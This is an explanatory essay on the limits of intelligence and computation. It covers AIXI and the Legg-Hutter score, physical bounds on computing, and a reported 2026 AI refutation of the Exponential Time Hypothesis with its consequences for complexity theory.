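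The argument is weak where it moves from computing to understanding. Searle invented his room to show that a person can compute without understanding. The man inside answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, and he needn't understand a word of the language. Deutsch therefore has to assume that every explanation breaks down into pieces that a person can grasp and then put together. Time is also a problem, because reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work, and the reader might still not see why the theorem is true.

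The philosopher Colin McGinn holds the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn believes that people are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, because they observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and neither gives them access to both. He thinks the link is natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it.

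If McGinn is right, some things can be understood, but not by humans, however hard they try. Machines might not be able to understand them either, especially if they form their concepts from human writing. His view is hard to test, because a problem that no one has solved may be beyond human understanding or may just be difficult. Deutsch could also answer that monkeys don't explain anything, so their limits are weak evidence about the limits of creatures that do.

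AI may eventually supply better evidence. McGinn's view would look much stronger if machines kept producing results that worked but that no one could understand, even with patient machine tutors. Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof is weak evidence, because he made it so soon after the proof was released.

### Brains, tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor think comparing brains misses what matters for society, which is power rather than intelligence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that modern humans hardly differ in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. By that standard, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with those who lived before them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising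 indefinitely, but they think people can use measures such as audits, monitoring and strict access limits to prevent highly capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

Good brains are not enough for power, but they affect how quickly tools, institutions and everything else build up. Chimpanzees have had as long as people to accumulate tools and institutions, and have accumulated very few. A better brain may therefore add little in one generation but a great deal over many.

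Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with AI. Whether they are right depends on what the people contribute. They admit that in chess, a person paired with a program can hardly improve on the program's moves. But they regard chess as unusual because few jobs need superhuman speed. When a job does need it, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. In many other fields, including forecasting, they think chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people have almost reached that limit. If they are wrong and most jobs are like chess, people with AI will be as capable as AI alone only if they follow its advice.

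### Three ways to transform production

On Noahpinion Smith describes three ways in which machines could transform production without becoming much better than people at reasoning.

Smith calls the first "smart matter". The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling and which nobody knows how to raise by much, but a society can keep building chips and robots. He compares this to learning how to make new land in any city. Better batteries make robots more practical, and a robot doesn't have to carry its own intelligence. A robot the size of an ant could take instructions from a data centre the size of a football field.

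The second way concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. The company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Not even its employees can fully explain how they make them, because the method consists of a vast number of small tricks and each employee knows different ones. Chinese refiners of rare earths have spent four decades building up similar know-how. Smith suggests that American refiners could catch up by putting sensors throughout their plants and giving workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do. AI would search the recordings for small improvements to try, and the successful ones would lead to further experiments. This requires handling huge amounts of data quickly, but no great brilliance.

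Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of knowledge. Because so much of it is unwritten, they expect AI to learn it slowly, separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation, with firms unwilling to share their data. They compare AlphaZero, which mastered games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of trial and improvement because mistakes on the road are dangerous. A refinery probably falls somewhere in between. A failed batch wastes money but seldom kills anyone, so managers can allow many experiments. But each experiment lasts as long as the chemistry takes, so AI can speed up progress mainly by choosing better experiments or running more at once.

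Smith's third way is the most speculative. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to converse, although nobody can say exactly how they do it. Smith suspects that other phenomena, perhaps including plasma, turbulence and economies, follow what he calls "cloud laws", which are too complex for a person to understand or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. Protein folding may be another example.

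Smith argues that if cloud laws are common, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older tools could match AI at science, because people have to simplify whatever they tell one another. Yudkowsky describes a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. The match suggests that people are bad at combining their thinking, which supports Smith's argument, but a single game is weak evidence.

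This third way hardly belongs with the other two. A machine that discovered laws no group of people could discover would be more intelligent than people in the ordinary sense of the word. Chollet could still say that it learned no more efficiently than a person and simply had more memory and data. Even if he were right, people would be close to the limit only by his definition of intelligence, and the machine could still discover far more than they could.

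## The best possible agent in theory

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and builds the Legg-Hutter score from that definition. The score covers every computable task and gives each a fixed weight, so it has an exactly defined maximum. The best value of Chollet's ratio is unknown because nobody has settled which tasks it should cover.

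### Building the score

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it deals with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and wins a dollar if it was right. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias can do better.

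Which agent earns the most total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the first leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000, the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid having to choose a period by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent's result in an environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

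There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

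They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, or *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of −*K*. The score is then

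Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

where Σ means adding up over all computable environments. Here is the calculation for just three environments, with unrealistically short programs:

| Environment | *K* in bits | Weight | Generalist's *V* | Chess program's *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The generalist scores about 0.091 and the chess program about 0.017. Legg and Hutter likewise expect Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, to score lower than a very simple program that only records which actions have brought rewards.

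The score cannot exceed 1, because no *V* exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that one of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does, so no agent can reach 1. If that environment has a weight of 0.001, no agent can score above 0.999.

Agents that learn faster tend to score higher, since mistakes usually reduce reward, but the score doesn't depend on how much computing an agent does. A gigantic look-up table would score as well as a program that gave the same answers. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. Their maximum is therefore closer to a limit on capability than to a limit on Chollet's ratio, although it also depends on learning efficiency.

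### How AIXI works

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights as its initial probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others. It drops any hypothesis that ruled out what happened, which is why *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes its learning as a process of elimination. If the shortest program for "add 2 each time" has 20 bits and the one for the complicated formula has 40, AIXI at first considers the simple rule about a million times as likely, but it drops that rule if the next number is 58.

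To choose an action, AIXI looks at every way the future might go, works out the rewards under each remaining hypothesis, and averages them, weighted by probability. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. It doesn't need a separate instruction to explore. Suppose one lever always pays 50 cents, while an untried lever has a 20% chance of always paying a dollar and otherwise pays nothing. With three pulls left, sticking to the known lever earns $1.50, while trying the new lever once and then keeping the better one earns $1.40 on average. With 100 pulls left, the figures are $50 and $59.60, so AIXI would try the new lever.

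AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent can expect more reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note if the player says yes. By the 13th note, any intelligent player would be saying yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive.

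Specialised programs can also beat AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that a large neural network might do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set grew broader, provided both had the same training data.

AIXI also doesn't always learn to act as well as possible, however long it has. According to Leike and Hutter, it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but may never discover the results of actions it doesn't try.

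### Why a perfect learner still makes mistakes

AIXI makes its predictions by a method called Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proved a limit on its errors. The proof compares it with a forecaster who already knows the rules of the environment. If the forecaster gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0 and Solomonoff induction gives it 70%, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the limit on the expected total of these squared errors, over all the predictions it will ever make, as

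*K* × ln 2 ÷ 2

The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.693. For an environment of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is therefore at most about 347, whether the learner makes a thousand predictions or a billion. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is at most 0.00035, or a typical error of less than two percentage points. But the limit doesn't help for a learner who makes only 300 predictions, because 300 squared errors can't add up to more than 300.

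*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that if nothing in the environment happens by chance, the probabilities the method gives to wrong answers add up to at most *K* × ln 2, or about 693 when *K* is 1,000 bits.

These are upper limits, so they don't by themselves prove that a perfect learner must make mistakes, but an example does. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds a machine that repeats the list of results forever. The machine's shortest program will almost certainly have about 1,000 bits, most of them taken up by the list. On the first run through the list, no learner can, on average, predict more than half the results correctly, because the earlier tosses carry no information about the later ones. If a learner gives each result a probability of 50%, its squared errors will be 0.25 each, or 250 in total, which is not far below the limit of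 347.

More thought would not help, because the missing information is in the machine and the learner has to observe it. The learner could avoid the mistakes by reading the list beforehand, but it would then get the same 1,000 bits from the list. Even a superintelligence that had read every book would have to observe anything the books didn't settle.

Solomonoff's limit also doesn't show when the errors will occur. A machine that prints a billion 0s and then only 1s has a very short program, but a learner that has seen only 0s will probably fail to predict the first 1.

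The guarantee is weaker when only part of a sequence is predictable. Suppose a machine tosses a coin for each new bit and prints every result twice, so that only the second copy can be predicted. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) proved in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for some patterns of this general kind, the errors on the predictable bits can add up without limit, although the squared errors cannot. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would behave like this.

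### A maximum that no machine can reach

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out *K* in every case. Being certain that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify them all, a result known as the halting problem. A shorter program that is still running might eventually produce the same output, however long it has already run.

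*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. It describes AIXI as computable "in the limit", which means that a program could keep revising its answer until it was right, though there might be no way to tell when it was. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this holds only for agents that come within some chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward, not for AIXI itself.

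Computable agents can nonetheless get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a look-up table that contains AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps, where *k* is large enough that later rewards hardly matter. The proof shows that such a table exists, but not that anyone could build it. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps would need about 100 billion billion entries, and there is no general way to work out what they should be.

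Computable agents have a performance ceiling, but for any program someone writes, a better one is possible. The improvements must eventually become tiny, as with the machine that reads medical scans for signs of cancer.

Approximating the best possible agent by brute force takes an impractical amount of computation. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. Each further bit doubles the work. Even if computing power grew tenfold every year, the search could cover programs only about three bits longer each year. Planning requires still more computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step ahead.

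Practical methods have to search much more selectively. One idea is to count a program's running time as well as its length, which gives a measure of simplicity that computers can calculate. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, because predicting text well amounts to finding a short description of it. They see this as some evidence, but not proof, that present methods could lead to superintelligence.

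### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so every value of *K* assumes a particular *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs. The choice of machine matters little for prediction, because adding an interpreter lets a program for one machine run on another. This changes *K* by at most the interpreter's length and raises the limit on errors by a fixed amount.

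For agents, the choice of reference machine can matter enormously, as Leike and Hutter showed in 2015. They constructed a machine that gives nearly all the initial probability to one hypothesis, which is that the world behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. If AIXI gives this hypothesis a probability of 99%, any departure has an expected value of at most 1% of the maximum reward, so AIXI sticks to the routine as long as the routine yields more than that. Since it never departs, it never sees any evidence against the hypothesis. If the routine predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, whereas coin flips would be right about half the time.

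An AIXI built for one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence.

One reply is that their machines are contrived, and they agree. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One could count a machine as natural only if a short interpreter connects it to a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard.

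Another reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. Leike and Hutter describe an agent whose results approach the best possible on average, whichever reference machine it starts from. To do this, it must try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also destroy its own prospects and still count as optimal, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

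I think the objection leaves the existence of a ceiling intact, since the score stays below 1 on every reference machine.

How far any particular agent is below the limit depends on the reference machine, so the theory can't settle whether Chollet is right that people are close to that limit.

### Whether all computable worlds are relevant

Most computable environments are nothing like the real world, so an agent could do well on average but badly in the real world. Legg and Hutter themselves suggest that people might not score much better than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. If so, the score is a poor guide to which systems could run a company or cure a disease.

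Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the score to tasks that interest people now or might in future. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Giving them less weight would be a milder change, but someone would have to choose the new weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection would apply again.

A better reply, which applies to AIXI but not to the score, is that once AIXI has observed this world for long enough, hypotheses that describe very different worlds will have lost nearly all their probability. What it would do in those worlds then hardly affects its decisions in this one.

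This assumes that our world is computable. *Universal Intelligence* defends the assumption by arguing that all known physical laws are computable, including those of quantum theory and chaotic systems. Even if some law were uncomputable, a computable approximation could be accurate enough for most purposes.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. This is a serious gap in a theory of superintelligence, because a real system runs on hardware in the world and may have to deal with copies of itself.

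Simply adding the missing hypotheses doesn't work. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are each trying to predict the other. If Alice's strategy is missing from Bob's list of hypotheses, Bob can add it, but his own strategy may then change. Alice then has to add Bob's new strategy to her list, which may change her strategy, and so on without end.

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, solve this in theory with agents that treat themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions along with everything else. To stop the endless revision, they use an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. This oracle can answer questions about agents that consult it, and it avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random.

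Such agents can behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical copies must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Under standard game theory, each should betray. One of these new agents can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so decide to cooperate.

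The new theory's agents are still uncomputable, and all of them must use the same oracle. The problem of the feared routine may also get worse, because an agent can now take departing from its routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely change its own program while keeping its original goals.

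## Limits set by physics and by the difficulty of computation

The theory of AIXI places no limit on computation. A real machine needs energy, memory and time to compute, and physics limits all three. There are also mathematical limits, because some problems have no general method of solution and others may take more steps than any machine could carry out.

### Energy and heat

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this happens because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the information the cell held must move either to another part of the memory or into the random motion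 of molecules, which is heat.

At room temperature, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit of information is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then running, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. At Landauer's minimum, that would be enough to erase about 3 × 10^29 bits a second.

Real chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit calculations a second on 700 watts. A data centre that used all 946 megawatts to run such chips would do about 1.4 × 10^21 calculations a second. At the limit, the same power could erase about 240 million bits per calculation. If a calculation in ordinary logic erases roughly a thousand bits, chips could become about 240,000 times as efficient. If their efficiency doubled every two years, they would get there in about 36 years.

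Cooling the computer lowers the minimum heat, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Designers can do better by avoiding steps that lose information. In the 1950s John von Neumann supposed that every logical step had to give off this minimum heat, but Landauer found that only steps which lose information do. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out its input from its output. AND gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so it loses information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of reversible steps, which in principle need not give off any heat. Engineers have built circuits of this kind that waste considerably less energy. Some heat is unavoidable in practice, since a computer makes errors and has to erase them.

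### Speed and memory

Energy limits speed as well. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second, which is its energy, *mc*², divided by Planck's constant. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's own limit relies on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, by which a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ* ÷ 2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Every logical step requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most

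2*E* ÷ π*ħ*

steps a second. For one kilogram this comes to 5.4 × 10^50. More processors don't raise the total, because ten processors that share the energy equally each run at a tenth of the speed.

Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram, one-litre "laptop" that reaches this limit. All its matter would have turned into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. A less extreme design keeps its atoms intact, stores one bit in each nucleus and performs about 10^40 steps a second. It would still need reversible logic, because if each step erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Engineers would therefore be limited by heat long before they reached the limit on speed.

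The limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* ÷ (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. That is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram and each metre of radius. For a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre, it comes to 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates that the laptop would hold only about 2 × 10^31. Black holes reach the bound, but a black hole of one kilogram would be so tiny that it could store only about 4 × 10^16 bits, or roughly five million gigabytes.

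These limits are enormous but finite. A sphere with finite memory can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, so there are only finitely many different machines of a given size and energy, and one of them must be the best on any given measure. Capability could have no maximum only if machines could keep getting bigger or using more energy. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends the calculation to all the matter in the universe, which can have performed at most about 10^120 steps since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits.

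### Why size costs speed

Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel Earth's diameter, so a message and its reply between opposite sides of a planet-sized computer would take at least 85 milliseconds. A one-way signal across a human brain takes about 5 milliseconds. A processor running at a billion steps a second would take 43 million steps while a message crossed the planet-sized computer. For a computer as wide as Earth's orbit, the one-way delay would be nearly 17 minutes.

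Such a machine could still do a huge amount of work that divides into separate parts, but it would be poor at a long argument in which each step needed facts from the far side of the machine. Lloyd concludes that a computer should spread its energy out for parallel tasks and concentrate it in a small space for serial ones.

### Where physical limits matter first

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that even a superintelligence would face:

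| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light and the limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein |
| Real time | Weather, organisms and economies change at their own pace, and experiments on them have to wait unless a simulation is accurate enough |
| Handling matter | Some arrangements of matter are impossible in a finite space with finite energy, and building anything takes time |
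| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, and some statements have no proof |

They admit that the list gives little help with concrete questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

The second and third rows will probably matter long before the first. As with a refinery's experiments, a five-year drug trial takes five years even if a machine designed the drug in a second. A good enough simulation could shorten the wait, but its makers would need data to show it was good enough.

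### What no program can do

The last two rows of the table concern computation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has long insisted that the time and memory a computation needs matter as well as whether it is possible at all. He argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that these requirements bear on questions about knowledge and machine minds that philosophers usually discuss without considering them. But some tasks are impossible with any amount of time and memory, such as solving the halting problem, which, as discussed earlier, prevents AIXI from being run.

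In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H answers yes, D runs for ever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers that it runs for ever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

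Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is closely related to Turing's result. It applies to any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic. Some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from such a set. A version of this follows from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. If a set of true axioms that a computer could list settled every claim that some program runs for ever, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching all possible proofs until it found one that settled the claim. A superintelligence could add more axioms, but the longer list would leave other statements undecided.

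Both theorems apply to every computer, however advanced, but they rule out much less than people sometimes suppose. A company only needs a program that can check its own software for endless loops, not every possible program, and that is often possible. Neither theorem limits machines more than people, unless people can do something that no computer can.

Mathematicians have also proved that some tasks need a minimum number of steps. Sorting 1,000 names by comparing two at a time takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. The names could be in 1,000 × 999 × ... × 1 orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible. A program that sorts names into piles by their letters avoids this limit because it never compares two names. For most problems of practical interest, nobody can prove a strong limit that covers every method. *Exhaustive Search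 Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such proofs as far beyond current techniques. Theorists have therefore relied on conjectures, and in October 2026 one of the most important turned out to be false.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conjecture concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition involves at most three variables, and the solver must determine whether any choice of values meets every condition. People can express many problems in this form, including circuit design. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices, so 400 variables allow more choices than the 10^120 steps in Lloyd's bound for the universe.

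The best algorithms for such problems barely improved on brute force after more than 50 years of effort, according to Beame (2024) in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*. In August 2026 the record for 3-SAT was about 1.307^*n* steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For 100 variables, that reduces the work from 10^30 steps to about 400 billion, but each extra variable still adds 31% to the work.

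In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) states that for some fixed number *ε* above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(*εn*) steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible growth factor approaches 2, the factor for brute force, as conditions are allowed to contain more variables.

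On 16 October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a proof that ETH is false, as GeekWeek reported in *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The companies published the proofs ten days later, and both had checked them in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker result than the written paper, but one that still refutes ETH. SETH falls with it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to the power of

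*C* × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. Since √(log *n*) eventually outgrows log log *n*, the exponent falls below *εn* for every *ε*, provided *n* is large enough.

Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions. It converts the puzzle into a network in which each pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of values its strings can take. The count is a sum over all possible values of the strings, where each term is the product of the matching table entries. The algorithm rewrites this sum as easier sums, some added and some subtracted, with exactly the same total. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

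Each extra level of repetition squares the number of nodes, which doubles its logarithm. With the best known pieces, each level also cuts the exponent by a factor of √2, so the saving grows only with the square root of that logarithm. At a million variables, even if *C* were 1, the exponent would be 0.97*n*, compared with *n* for trying every possibility.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm becomes faster than the best older ones. After several improvements, the crossover was at about 2^420 conditions for puzzles with as many conditions as variables, and at an estimated 2^8,600,000,000 variables for 3-SAT in general. The universe has room for about 2^299 bits, so nobody could write down a puzzle that large. The refutation therefore changed what theorists believe without making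 any real puzzle easier. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built on the same plan can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

### Which hardness results lost their support

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed ETH, according to GeekWeek. A typical theorem in them has the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least a certain number of steps." Such theorems are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions.

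Some of the conclusions are now known to be false, including the one about Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest group of people of whom no two know each other. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms also give faster methods for this problem and many like it. Other conclusions might still be true. For example, if the chosen group must form a connected network, expressing that requirement in 3-SAT takes about *n* log *n* variables, and the new saving is too small to make up for the extra factor of log *n*.

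SETH had also supported limits on everyday tasks. For example, it implied that finding the fewest edits that turn one string of *n* letters into another, as biologists do with DNA, takes close to *n*² steps in the worst case. The refutation of SETH removes that argument but does not provide a faster method.

Brunner and colleagues show that much of the field can be rebuilt on an older and weaker conjecture. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, or SH, dates from 1990 and says that the exponent cannot fall to a power of the puzzle's length below 1, such as the length to the power of 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent grows more slowly than *n* but faster than *n*^0.99. For four problems, the two conjectures exclude these exponents:

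| Problem | Excluded if ETH were true | Excluded if SH is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set, *n* people | Anything that grows more slowly than *n* | *n*^0.99 |
| Round trip through every point of a flat network | Anything that grows more slowly than √*n* | *n*^0.49 |
| Placing guards on hilly terrain | Anything that grows more slowly than the cube root of *n* | *n*^0.33 |
| Choosing one point from each of *k* rows so that all are linked | Anything that grows more slowly than *k* log *k* | *k*^0.99 |

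SH excludes any power below the full one, so 0.999 could replace 0.99. It is too coarse to separate bounds that differ only by factors of log *n*. In the last row, an exponent proportional to *k* would contradict ETH but is compatible with SH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) mentions Stefan Szeider's proposal to keep the old limit for that problem as a separate hypothesis.

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports Daniel Lokshtanov's estimate that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look because of the result. Ryan Williams, a known sceptic about ETH, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated. In the French version of the interview, Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Impagliazzo said that the result doesn't threaten computer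 security, but that later work might force people to strengthen encryption and might expose data they protected years ago.

The main evidence for ETH was that capable people had tried for decades to beat it and failed. Such evidence is weaker now that machines can find ideas people missed, and SH and the security of modern ciphers rest partly on the same kind of evidence. But the machines beat ETH by a very small margin, so anyone who took it as a sign that large logic puzzles are very hard in the worst case has little reason to change their mind.

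### The Fourier transform

A Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a second of recorded music, into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about *n*² steps for *n* samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute Fourier transforms and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The mathematician David Harvey wrote that month that many people had believed *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication.

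Seven weeks later OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform within one model of computation. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), the minimum is about *n*√(log *n*) operations, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Ignoring constant factors, a million samples would need about 4.5 million operations, compared with 20 million for the standard fast Fourier transform.

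The new limit is a theorem, so no AI will overturn it as one overturned the old belief. But it covers only linear circuits, which add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof that linear circuits need on the order of *n* log *n* steps applies only if all the constants are small, so the faster circuits must use large ones somewhere. Programs can also do better when a signal contains only a few frequencies, because they can find those frequencies without reading every sample.

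### P versus NP

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a completed sudoku. The *P* versus *NP* question is whether the two classes are the same. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson accepts that a fair paraphrase is whether brute-force search is ever essentially the best method.

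Refuting ETH didn't settle P versus NP, because the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithms, though less than exponential, still grows far faster than any fixed power of *n*. The problem was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). Nearly all specialists expect the classes to differ, but they disagree about when anyone will prove it. After a week of AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine."

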